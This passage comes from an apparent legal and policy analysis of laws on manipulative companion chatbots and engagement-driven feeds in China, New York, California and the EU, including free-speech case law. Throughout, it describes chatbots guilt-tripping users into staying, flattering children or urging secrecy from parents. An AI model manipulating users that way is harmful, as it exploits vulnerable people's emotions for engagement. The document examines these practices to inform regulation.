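| California, SB 1119 | Main duties from July 2027 | Yes, for children; examples include discouraging breaks and disproportionate flattery |

Washington's wording nearly describes the companion's plea in the opening example. If the app sent that message to a 15-year-old in Seattle next year, the main question for a prosecutor would be whether the company had taken reasonable measures to prevent it.

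### China's rules for adults and children

China's Interim Measures for human-like interaction services also protect adults. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies published the final version on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

When the draft appeared, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) considered it unclear whether the rules would cover only companion chatbots or almost all chatbots. The final version covers services that imitate a person's character, thinking and manner of speaking to provide continuing emotional interaction. It excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants and educational tools that do not involve such interaction. A general chatbot could still be covered or excluded, depending on how people use it.

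A Japanese law firm has translated the whole text in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Four of its articles bear on manipulation:

- **Article 8** forbids excessive catering to users that induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. It also forbids psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions and harms their lawful interests.
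- **Article 10** forbids providers to make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence.
- **Article 18** requires a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, and a prominent AI notice when a user shows signs of excessive dependence.
- **Article 19** requires an easy way out. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not obstruct them by continuing the conversation.

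Article 8 only partly lists forbidden conduct, because both of its prohibitions also require some kind of damage. An official would have to show that dependence had harmed a user's relationships, which is at least as hard as proving harm under the AI Act. Article 10 regulates the objective, so it could apply to a company that trains its model to make users dependent. The company in the farewell example would probably reply that its goal was for users to return the next day, and the article leaves unclear when retention becomes dependence.

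Article 19 is much easier to apply to the plea, because it covers the message whether the chatbot uses guilt, curiosity or a joke, and an official need not classify it. However, the user must have asked to leave, and "I should sleep soon" may not count as a request. Fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but regulators can also order a service to stop.

Children get stricter rules. Providers may not offer them virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use other human-like services.

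Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares the Chinese draft with the earlier New York and California laws. Xin describes an American approach that lets adults decide how close to get to a machine and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, and a Chinese approach that treats users as vulnerable and builds social values into the product. This difference still holds for adults, but newer laws in New York and California have weakened it for children.

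The Chinese rules have domestic critics too. Dong and Wang (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the definitions need work and the criteria for vulnerable groups are too simple. They propose considering a user's mental state. That could help a lonely student, whom the AI Act's closed list of vulnerabilities leaves out, but companies would have to assess users' mental states to comply.

### Which replies the lists catch

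The table shows how the New York and California lists apply to replies a chatbot might give a 15-year-old. The New York entries follow the literal text because the bill has no general exception for helpful replies.

| Reply | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| "You're leaving already? I'll be lonely." | Forbidden | On the list |
| "Before you go, there's a trick in that last question most people miss." | Possibly allowed | Probably on the list, as discouraging a break |
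| "Don't tell your parents about our chats." | Forbidden | On the list |
| "I think your second opening paragraph is stronger." | Forbidden if it is a personal opinion | Allowed |
| Playing a Paris waiter so that the user can practise French | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
| "How are you feeling about tomorrow's exam?", unprompted | Forbidden | Allowed |
| "You mentioned a nut allergy last week, so I've left out the almonds." | Forbidden | Allowed, because the memory rule exempts safety |
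| "Well done, that's correct." | Probably allowed | Allowed |

The second row shows the biggest gap in New York's list. In the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, curiosity hooks, which promise one more thing, kept people in the conversation longer than any emotional plea did. A chatbot can use a hook without claiming to have feelings or flattering anyone. New York's engagement clause applies only when the pursuit of engagement overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails, so a company could keep using hooks if its guardrails do not mention them. The attorney general could close this gap by regulation if a hook counts as simulating companionship or deceiving minors, but neither description fits very well.

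The memory rule, by contrast, is too broad. It should stop a companion chatbot from using what a child confided last month about a divorce to keep the child talking tonight. But "matters personal to the user" could include a favourite football team, and the health clause could stop a chatbot from being careful with a child who mentioned self-harm yesterday. New York's 2025 law still requires a crisis response when the child raises self-harm, but a well-designed service would also remember earlier mentions of it. California deals with this by excluding information needed for the child's safety from its definition of persistent memory.

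Some items are easy to recognise in a transcript, such as a chatbot claiming to be human, asking for money to continue the relationship or telling a child to hide the relationship from a parent. Flattery is harder to recognise, because the reader has to judge whether the praise was deserved. An investigator needs earlier conversations to find a breach of the memory rule, and may need the company's instructions and training records to show that engagement overrode the guardrails.

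Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, made a similar criticism when Hochul signed the bill, asking "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The attorney general can partly answer that question in regulations, but the law takes effect at the beginning of January.

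In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objects to the scope of an earlier version of the bill, which defined the covered systems in nearly the same way as the final one. It lists school tutoring tools, language-learning apps and coding assistants as products that do not cause the harms of companion chatbots. The final version exempts such a tool only if it cannot answer questions outside its purpose, and developers often build these products on general models that can. The Business Council represents companies that would bear the costs, but its examples are fair.

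In 2024, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued for restraint and urged policymakers to study the benefits and risks of AI companions further. A more restrained statute could keep the items on self-harm, secrecy, sexual material, false claims to be human and emotional pressure to stay or pay, but drop those on opinions and role-play and permit memory that serves the child. Such a law would still cover the companion's plea, and companies would have less reason to comply by shutting children out. Character.AI did that in November 2025, when it stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

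### Why adults are mostly left out

New York's list would make little sense for adults. A widower may want a companion that remembers yesterday's conversation and asks how he slept, and a novelist may want one that plays the villain. Adults can also reasonably ask a chatbot for its opinion. A law protecting adults would need to be much closer to Washington's rule on feigned distress or China's rule on leaving.

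Legislators have mostly not tried to extend these lists to adults. Protecting children has support from both parties, and the California Senate passed SB 1119 by 39 votes to none. Courts also allow states more room to protect children than adults. If the 20,000 dependent users of the invented companion app were American adults whose age the company had checked, these lists would give them almost nothing beyond notices and a crisis protocol. The FTC Act and state consumer laws would still apply, but they require proof of deception or injury.

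### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

The First Amendment binds the states as well as Congress. If a chatbot's replies are protected speech, a law that forbids particular replies needs a strong justification. If the replies are not protected, a state could regulate them as it regulates car brakes.

The best-known ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in federal court in Florida. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's words as it protects films and video games.

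In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model qualified. But she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

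The ruling is often cited for more than it decided. Judge Conway issued it before considering any evidence and left open the possibility of reaching a different conclusion later. It also does not bind other courts. Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

There is a serious argument that chatbot output is not speech. A novelist who invents a cruel character chooses the character's words and means something by them, whereas nobody at the companion company chose the plea or knew it existed. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media, suggesting that AI might weaken the link between a platform's moderation decisions and the people who hold constitutional rights.

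The objection based on users' rights is harder to answer. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda addressed to them. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, regardless of any rights the foreign senders had. Someone who asks a chatbot about abortion law has a similar interest in the answer. If chatbot output had no protection, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor. China's Article 8 bans both psychological manipulation and content contrary to "core socialist values", which shows how easily one list can combine rules against manipulation with political censorship. Higher courts will therefore probably protect at least some chatbot output, and argue about how much.

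A company will also struggle to persuade an American judge that the chatbot's plea was the company's own expression if its lawyers have told a European regulator that nobody intended the plea.

### Whether ranking is editorial choice

Feeds raise the same issue, with the complication that people usually make the posts and the model only orders them. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Texas and Florida laws that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform engages in expression when it compiles and curates other people's speech under its own standards, much as a newspaper does. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined the laws' full range of applications.

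In a footnote to the opinion, the Court said it was not dealing with feeds that respond solely to users' behaviour, without regard to independent content standards. Those feeds matter most here, and the video feed that learned to keep its viewer watching past midnight comes close to being one. Most real feeds combine content standards with responses to users' behaviour. For example, a platform may demote hate speech under its own policy and then rank the rest by predicted engagement.

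The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, considered the free-speech objection in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025). The case concerned SB 976, a 2024 California law that bars platforms from giving minors personalised "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, argued that the law suppressed editorial choice. The court largely declined to block it, reasoning that whether a feed is expressive depends on how its algorithm works, so NetChoice could not settle the question for all its members without evidence from each of them. The court did block a rule on showing minors the number of likes on a post, which it considered a restriction on content.

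Individual platforms can still bring their own challenges after the ruling, but they may have to disclose how their ranking works, which they generally prefer to keep private. Winning could also expose them to lawsuits over what they recommend. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, reasoned from *Moody* that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression. It concluded that the federal law shielding platforms from liability for other people's posts did not protect TikTok from a lawsuit over the death of a 10-year-old who had seen a "blackout challenge" video.

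California has since gone further with AB 1709, signed on the same day as SB 1119, which bars platforms from offering "addictive" features such as infinite scroll and autoplay to users under 16, even with a parent's consent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged a veto. Lecher reports that it argued the definition of these features is broad enough to amount to a full ban on social media for under-16s and would cut them off from essential information. Taken by itself, the autoplay rule should be easier to defend than a rule on ranking, because autoplay works the same way whatever the next video contains.

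### Content rules and commercial speech

A law is content-based if officials have to look at what a message says to decide whether it is legal. The Supreme Court applies strict scrutiny to most such laws, as it explained in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015). The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses if a less restrictive rule would work.

New York calls its twelve items "design features", but nine of them begin with "generate" and describe outputs. An official would have to read a chatbot's reply to tell whether it offered an opinion, flattered a child or made an emotional appeal. If the outputs are protected speech, those nine items are very likely content-based restrictions.

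Children's safety is a compelling interest, but states have lost cases that relied on it. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The state's studies showed small correlations with aggression and did not prove that the games caused it. Evidence on companion chatbots has a similar weakness. De Freitas and colleagues ran their farewell experiment on adults and measured how long they stayed, not whether they came to harm. The deaths of Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer are strong grounds for crisis protocols, but weaker grounds for barring a chatbot from telling a 16-year-old which essay is better.

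Tailoring would also be a problem, because a court could compare New York's list with California's and ask why New York needs to ban all flattery when California bans only "disproportionate" flattery. Both laws contain severability clauses, so a judge who rejected one item could leave the rest in force.

Advertising gets less protection. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), a state may ban commercial speech that is misleading or concerns illegal activity. It may restrict other commercial speech if the rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no broader than necessary. The fitness chatbot's invented deadline therefore has no constitutional protection. California's rule against asking for purchases to maintain a relationship is also fairly safe. Whether a state may ban the companion's plea is less certain, because the plea doesn't propose a sale, although the company profits when the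 user stays.

Laws that require only a notice are safer still from free-speech challenges. Since *Zauderer* (1985), courts have been lenient towards rules that make businesses disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about their services, and "this is an AI" is such a fact. That may help explain why states began with notices, even though there is limited evidence that notices reduce a chatbot's influence.

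*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) makes it harder to regulate persuasion as such. Vermont had restricted drug companies' use of doctors' prescribing records to tailor their sales pitches. The Supreme Court struck down the law and said that a state may not quiet speech because it finds it too persuasive. A law against manipulation therefore has to identify something other than effectiveness, such as a falsehood, an obstacle to leaving or the exploitation of a child.

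### Design, conduct and the protection of minors

States can reply that they are regulating a product. California's limits on session length, memory and push notifications apply whatever the chatbot is discussing. But they still reduce how much speech a teenager can receive, so a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, which asks whether the rule serves an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. A parent's power to change the defaults should help the state, but its case is weakest for a 17-year-old whose parents have not linked an account.

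China's rule on letting users leave a conversation would also fit this argument well. A state could require a chatbot to end the conversation when a user clearly asks, without specifying what it may say at other times. The rule would have to allow some form of farewell, such as "goodnight".

A rule can face demanding free-speech scrutiny even if the government says it regulates conduct. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the government defended a ban on supporting terrorist groups as a rule about conduct. The Supreme Court upheld the ban but still applied demanding scrutiny, because the conduct that triggered the ban in that case was communicating a message. New York's items on opinions and emotional appeals would face the same difficulty.

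Even a ban on encouraging suicide may be open to a free-speech objection. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court heard the case of a man who had posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged people to kill themselves. It struck down the state's ban on "encouraging" or "advising" suicide but upheld the ban on *assisting* it. By that reasoning, New York's wording, "facilitate suicide", is legally safer than "endorsement or promotion", though a court might well let a state restrict more speech when a chatbot is talking to a child.

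The protection of minors also supports age checks, but more strongly for some content than for other content. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify users' ages. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because minors have no right to that material and the law burdened adults only incidentally. Minors' rights to a chatbot's opinions are not limited in the same way. *Paxton* therefore strongly supports New York's item on sexually explicit material, but gives much weaker support to checking an adult's age before a chatbot can give its view of a film.

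States have a stronger case when they regulate deception. A chatbot that says it will be lonely is making a false statement about a product to its user, and the seller benefits. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that speech does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is false, but it distinguished lies told to gain something valuable. A rule against using false claims of feeling to keep customers would have a good chance of surviving, even for adults, though it would not cover a chatbot that keeps customers with true statements.

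### European review and a possible federal override

European courts would approach the same list differently. Article 11 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects expression, but Article 52 allows limits that have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, pursue a legitimate aim and are proportionate. Courts do not presume a rule invalid because an official has to read the message to apply it, and they generally protect commercial expression less than political debate. The UCPD's blacklist already bans particular sales statements on this basis. New York's ban on opinions could still fail in Europe, because a court would ask whether a narrower rule would protect children equally well.

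Congress could also displace the state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told advisers to draft a federal law overriding them. Levy reports that by late October 2026 Congress had still done little to regulate AI, and that Trump continued to dismiss concerns about the technology. The executive order can't repeal state statutes, and it excluded child-safety laws from the planned override. A state that extended its list to adults would lose that exclusion and the extra latitude that courts allow for protecting children.

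## Rules on what recommender systems show

New York's and California's lists of forbidden chatbot replies can't stop a video feed from keeping a viewer up past midnight, because the model behind the feed doesn't write anything. It influences viewers through which clips it picks and the order it shows them in, even if every clip is honest and made only to entertain. A doctor might recommend any one of ten videos about healthy eating, but a 15-year-old who watches all ten in a row, and ten more the next evening, may conclude that everyone else is on a diet.

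An authority therefore cannot point to a false statement. Nor can it compare the feed with a neutral one, because every order favours something. A chronological feed, for instance, favours accounts that post often. EU law mostly deals with this by regulating how platforms rank content. Platforms must explain their ranking, and the largest must also offer an alternative and study the risks. Two newer proposals would also restrict particular features.

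### Whether the AI Act's ban could cover a feed

The AI Act lists recommendations among the possible outputs of an AI system, so a feed easily meets the first condition of Article 5(1)(a). Identifying the manipulative technique is harder. A large platform that complies with the DSA has published its ranking criteria and offers a second feed, and its lawyers would cite both to show that it meets the European Commission's conditions for lawful persuasion. An authority could reply that viewers would not find out from either one that the model has learned to recognise when they are feeling low.

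The Commission's guidelines describe a music service that matches songs to users' moods and falls outside the ban partly because it avoids playing too many depressing songs. This could help an authority bring a case against a feed that detects a user's low mood and keeps showing them depressing content every night, because the feed would lack that safeguard.

The authority would still have to show that the feed appreciably impaired people's decisions and was reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It would probably fail if most viewers lost half an hour's sleep because of the feed. It might succeed if the feed kept showing self-harm videos to depressed teenagers after the company had learned of the problem. The DSA is more practical in both cases, because its duties on risk apply before anyone has proved that a particular person was harmed.

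### Explaining the ranking

Article 27 of the DSA requires all online platforms except small companies to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must give the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance and any options users have to change them. If there are several options, platforms must let users switch between them directly from the feed.

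TikTok's explanation, for example, lists user actions (such as liking, sharing or watching to the end), details of the video, and settings such as language and location. TikTok says that users' own behaviour, including time spent watching, generally counts most. A viewer would learn from this that watching a clip brings more like it, but not that clips which stop just before the ending do well, because the model learned that pattern from the data and nobody chose it as a criterion.

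Publishing the weights would reveal more. In 2023, Twitter released the weights it was using, which were 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply, and 75 for a reply that the post's author responded to. Anyone can see from these that the formula rewards posts that start arguments. Article 27 doesn't clearly require this much detail, and even the weights don't show which posts will provoke a particular user.

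Few users would read the explanation that Article 27 requires. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network whose terms included handing over their first-born child as payment, and 98% missed that clause. Article 27 is more useful to researchers and authorities, who can test whether a feed works as the company says.

### A feed without profiling

Article 38 applies only to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, which is the automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests or behaviour. The profiled version can remain the default.

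A feed that does not use profiling need not be chronological. When TikTok introduced such a feed in 2023, it said that users who turned off personalisation would see videos popular in their area and around the world. Clips can become popular because they hold attention by breaking off before the ending, so these users may still see many of them. The feed would no longer use data about each viewer's weak moments, which is a gain, but it would still favour videos that keep people watching.

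The DSA does not require platforms to publish how many people use the alternative, so there is little evidence on take-up. In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, about 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand. The share is probably lower on other platforms. The participants were Americans who had agreed to join a study, and X puts its two feeds side by side at the top of the screen.

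In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ruled that Meta must give Facebook and Instagram users an easily accessible feed without profiling and remember their choice. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, had brought the case. The apps had been returning users to the profiled feed when they closed the app or moved to another section. Meta said it would appeal. The case shows that a platform can offer the option the law requires and still make it hard for users to stay with it.

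Meta also has a commercial reason to do so. In experiments it ran with academics around the 2020 US election, people given a chronological feed spent less time on Facebook and Instagram. They also saw more posts from untrustworthy sources, so a feed without profiling is not better in every respect.

### Yearly risk assessments

Articles 34 and 35 apply to the same very large services and require much more of them. Each year, a company must assess the "systemic risks" its service creates, and it must do so again before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. These risks include harm to minors, public health and people's physical and mental wellbeing, as well as effects on elections. The company must consider how its recommender system contributes to each risk. It must then reduce the risks through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which may include changing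 the algorithm, and publish a report after an independent audit.

These articles could cover several harms that fall outside the AI Act's ban. A feed that made an electorate slightly angrier, or deprived 2 million people of a little sleep, might create a systemic risk even if no single user suffered significant harm. The weakness is that companies make the first assessment of the risks their own systems create. A coalition of civil society groups that reviewed the first published reports in 2025 complained that they concentrated on what users post, paid too little attention to design and included little data to show that the measures worked.

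The duty to assess a feature before launch has had one clear success. In April 2024, TikTok Lite, a slimmed-down version of the app, began giving users in France and Spain points for watching and liking videos. The Commission opened proceedings because TikTok had not assessed the risks first, and threatened to suspend the scheme. TikTok withdrew it and, in August, made a binding commitment not to bring it back in the EU. Unlike the ranking of the main feed, however, the scheme was new, optional and easy to remove.

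These duties already cover some chatbots. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of building the chatbot Grok into its platform, and extended an older investigation to cover X's move to a Grok-based recommender system. It could do both because X was already designated. No chatbot sold as a separate service had been designated by early 2026, although the Commission was considering designating ChatGPT. OpenAI had reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, far above the threshold. A companion app is harder to bring under these duties, whatever its size, because it hosts private conversations and is neither a search engine nor a place where users publish content.

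### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The Commission's proceedings against TikTok and Meta are the main test of whether Articles 34 and 35 can change a feed. On 6 February 2026, the Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive, citing its infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender system. A preliminary finding sets out the Commission's case, and the company can reply before any decision.

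The European Commission reasoned that TikTok keeps "rewarding" users with new content, which can put them into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. It also considered TikTok's screen-time reminders too easy to dismiss. Among other changes, the Commission wanted TikTok to phase out infinite scroll and introduce effective breaks. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

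In July, the Commission issued similar findings against Facebook and Instagram. It wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll, according to *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) notes that the Commission issued another finding against TikTok that month, on the protection of minors.

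Most recently, on 6 November, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had neither properly assessed nor reduced the "rabbit hole effect" of its For You feed. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the algorithm recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the content is about, for example, sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. According to Loupia (2026), in *C’est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs*, someone who taps "not interested" under a weight-loss video may still get others on the subject.

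This finding is the closest any authority has come to addressing harm caused by the order of items that are each honest, because it doesn't require proof that any single video broke a rule. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, says the finding closely echoes research by Amnesty International. In one study, published in 2023, Amnesty and its partners ran automated accounts that posed as 13-year-olds interested in mental health. After five or six hours, nearly half of the videos these accounts received were about mental health and potentially harmful, roughly ten times the share shown to accounts without that interest.

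The comparison with other accounts is good evidence that the feed concentrates such videos. It is weaker evidence of harm, because automated accounts can't show how the videos affect viewers, and few teenagers rewatch every sad clip as consistently as a program does. Amnesty's interviews with young people and bereaved parents provide some evidence of harm, but they can't show how common it is. The Commission may not need to prove that, because Articles 34 and 35 require it to show only that TikTok assessed a foreseeable risk poorly and did too little about it.

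It is less obvious what TikTok should do instead. If it removed infinite scroll, the next page could still contain ten more sad videos. Limiting how many videos on one theme appear in a row would prevent this, but TikTok would first have to label the themes, and some people who search for videos about depression find comfort in them. The United Kingdom regulates the content more directly. Under the regulator Ofcom's Online Safety Act codes, risky services must configure their feeds to keep suicide, self-harm and eating-disorder content away from children. That rule is easier to check, but it doesn't cover a stream of videos that are only gloomy.

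November's finding was the fifth against TikTok under the DSA. None has yet had far-reaching consequences for the company, according to the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026). The feed has continued to learn in the meantime, so by the time the Commission reaches a decision, TikTok may have retrained the model many times since investigators collected their evidence.

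### Addictive design in the two EU proposals

The proposed DFA and KIDS Act would turn some of what the Commission is arguing case by case into general rules. Stanciuc reports that Article 17 of the DFA covers features that are designed to encourage compulsive use, or whose designers could reasonably have foreseen that effect. It names autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI as possible causes. Companies would have to let people turn such features off. The Commission could update these rules by delegated act, as it could the blacklist of deceptive designs.

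The KIDS Act is stricter. Its Article 9 would forbid social media and video-sharing platforms to use designs that are intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, lists the designs it identifies:

- autoplay, and endless feeds without meaningful breaks;
- notifications designed to pull minors back;
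- rewards for posting or livestreaming;
- mechanisms that press users to return regularly or lose a benefit.

These protections would apply until the provider has established that a user is over 18, so adults who refuse an age check would get them too. Children aged 13 and 14 could use social media only through a parent's "mini account", which would limit screen time to an hour a day, according to *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (Smalley, 2026). Other parts of the same chapter cover recommender systems, AI companions and general chatbots. Parliament and the member states still have to agree to the proposal.

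The think tank ITIF (2026) criticises the definition, calling addictive design a "made-up category" because social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and the Commission cites no clinical evidence that the features cause it. It adds that people's use of books or television could also be called "compulsive" or "excessive".

The clinical point is correct but proves less than ITIF suggests, since the proposals concern compulsive or excessive use and do not require a diagnosis. There is also some evidence that the features matter, as an experiment with 76 Netflix users found that those who turned off autoplay watched less. The comparison with books is a more serious objection, because a law that cannot distinguish a gripping novel from a gripping feed gives companies little guidance. One difference is that companies test what holds users' attention and arrange the feed for each user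 accordingly, while a novel is the same for every reader. "Excessive" would also be easier to apply if it were defined by users' own intentions, such as how often they exceed a time limit they set for themselves.

### Leaving the work to users

The Commission considered a stronger rule for adults. According to BHRRC, a resource centre on business and human rights, the options under discussion in early 2025 included turning off addictive features by default and letting users opt out of algorithmic recommendations. The DFA's impact assessment later rejected turning off addictive features by default, partly over concerns that it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience.

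Domínguez de Olazábal argues that the result leaves people to protect themselves from designs that companies deliberately test and profit from. She fears that, as with cookie banners, companies would make the controls tedious, users would tire of them, and someone would then propose weakening the law. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to have to opt in. Those respondents chose to take part and already favoured regulation, so the figure is weak evidence of what the general public wants.

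Defaults do matter, though. When Apple began asking iPhone users in 2021 whether each app could track them, most refused, although far fewer had used the earlier off switch in the settings. Asking everyone once might be a reasonable compromise for autoplay. People who enjoy it could keep it, and the answers would be better evidence of what users want than a setting they have never opened.

A more basic limit is that an off switch can cleanly remove only a feature that is separate from the rest of the system. Autoplay is a separate piece of software, so an engineer can disconnect it. But the learned model that favours clips that break off before the ending also finds the viewer good cookery lessons, and no setting removes one behaviour without affecting the other. Similarly, a companion app could offer a setting that stops the chatbot from asking users to stay, but the chatbot might then learn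 to say something else that keeps them talking.

Domínguez de Olazábal also asks whether a feature covered by Article 17 could be unlawful under the DFA's general prohibitions even if users can turn it off. The proposal does not settle this, but the answer should be yes, because otherwise a company could make an aggressive design lawful by letting users turn it off.

### Adverts based on profiles

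Article 12 of the DFA would ban traders from using profiling to target adverts at anyone they know "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor. It would also ban them from targeting adverts through profiling that uses the GDPR's special categories of data, such as health, religion or sexual orientation. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this largely extends two existing DSA rules beyond online platforms. Platforms already covered by those rules are exempt, so the article would change little for adverts in TikTok's or Instagram's feed.

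Article 12 could matter more for chatbots. ChatGPT's private conversations are mostly outside the DSA's platform rules, but OpenAI is a trader, and it uses past chats to select adverts. Article 12 would probably forbid it from choosing an advert based on a user's earlier conversation about their depression. Matching an advert only to the current question may not count as profiling.

The proposal would be hardest to apply to inferred data. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that information which indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation is sensitive data, so a system that inferred from late-night scrolling that a viewer was depressed might well be using health data. Boredom and loneliness do not count as sensitive data, though they may be useful to advertisers. The proposal also says that traders don't have to process more data to find out who is a minor. This protects privacy, but it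 also gives a defence to companies that avoid learning their users' ages. None of these rules apply to the ordinary videos shown between adverts.

### Feed laws in American states and in China

New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both passed in 2024, define a feed as addictive if it selects or ranks posts using information associated with the user or their device. There are exceptions, such as for posts from accounts the user has chosen to follow. Minors can have an addictive feed only with a parent's consent. New York's restrictions take effect 180 days after the attorney general finalises the rules, which she published in draft in September 2025. California's currently apply only if the platform actually knows that a user is a minor, but from January 2027 platforms must take reasonable steps to determine users' ages.

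| Law | Whom it protects | What it restricts | Who can change the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFA, Article 17 (proposed) | All consumers | Features likely to encourage compulsive use | The user can switch them off |
| KIDS Act, Article 9 (proposed) | Minors, and anyone whose age is unknown | Designs intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use | Nobody, unless the user proves to be an adult |
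| New York, SAFE for Kids Act | Under-18s | Feeds ranked with data about the user | A parent |
| California, SB 976 | Under-18s | Feeds ranked with data about the user | A parent |
| California, AB 1709 | Under-16s | Features such as infinite scroll and autoplay | Nobody |
| China, 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms | All users | Models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending | The user can switch off personalised recommendations |

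The American definition avoids ITIF's objection, because nobody has to decide whether use is compulsive. An investigator can also test it easily by opening two accounts for 14-year-olds, lingering on dieting videos with one of them, and comparing the feeds. If the feeds differ, the platform is using the child's behaviour.

But the definition is a poor match for the harm. It covers a feed that uses a child's interest in astronomy to recommend better astronomy videos, but not a feed of followed accounts that have all learned to end their clips on a cliffhanger. A parent's consent also removes the protection completely, and a tired parent may consent just to dismiss the request, as adults do with cookie notices. These laws have also faced free-speech challenges.

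China's rules, in force since March 2022, require providers to let users turn off recommendations based on their personal characteristics and delete the tags the system uses to describe them. Providers also may not set up models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. This ban protects adults as well as children, but leaves officials to decide when a model has had either effect.

### Changing what the feed is trained to increase

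Under all these rules, a company can still train its feed on engagement and then restrict some of the results. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that manipulative and addictive designs predictably follow from business models that depend on engagement. EDRi's *Breaking the extractive digital business model* (2026) calls for fairness to be built into services by design and by default. A law could address the dependence on engagement by regulating the training objective, for example by requiring large feeds to give weight to what users prefer on reflection.

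Platforms already know how to do this. YouTube has long asked some viewers whether a video was worth their time and trained a model to predict what everyone else would have answered. A platform can add such a prediction to the ranking formula:

score = Σ w · P(action) + v · P(worth it)

Here *v* is the weight the company gives to users' considered judgement. In the earlier illustration, a cookery lesson scored 0.74 and the clip that breaks off before its ending scored 1.28. Suppose 70% of viewers would say the next day that the lesson had been worth watching, but 25% would say so of the clip. With *v* = 1, the lesson scores 1.44 and the clip 1.53, so the clip still ranks first. The lesson overtakes it only when *v* is above 1.2. A company could therefore say truthfully that it ranks by users' considered preferences while choosing a weight too low to change the ranking.

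In a 2023 study of Twitter, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and co-authors asked users to judge posts from their own algorithmic and chronological feeds. The algorithm favoured angry political posts that attacked the other side, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences made feeds less angry but tended to show people more posts from their own side.

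Companies may not adopt such a ranking voluntarily if it makes people use their products less. The New York Times reported in 2020 that Facebook had trained a model to demote posts that users considered "bad for the world". It worked, but people opened Facebook less often, and the company chose a weaker version.
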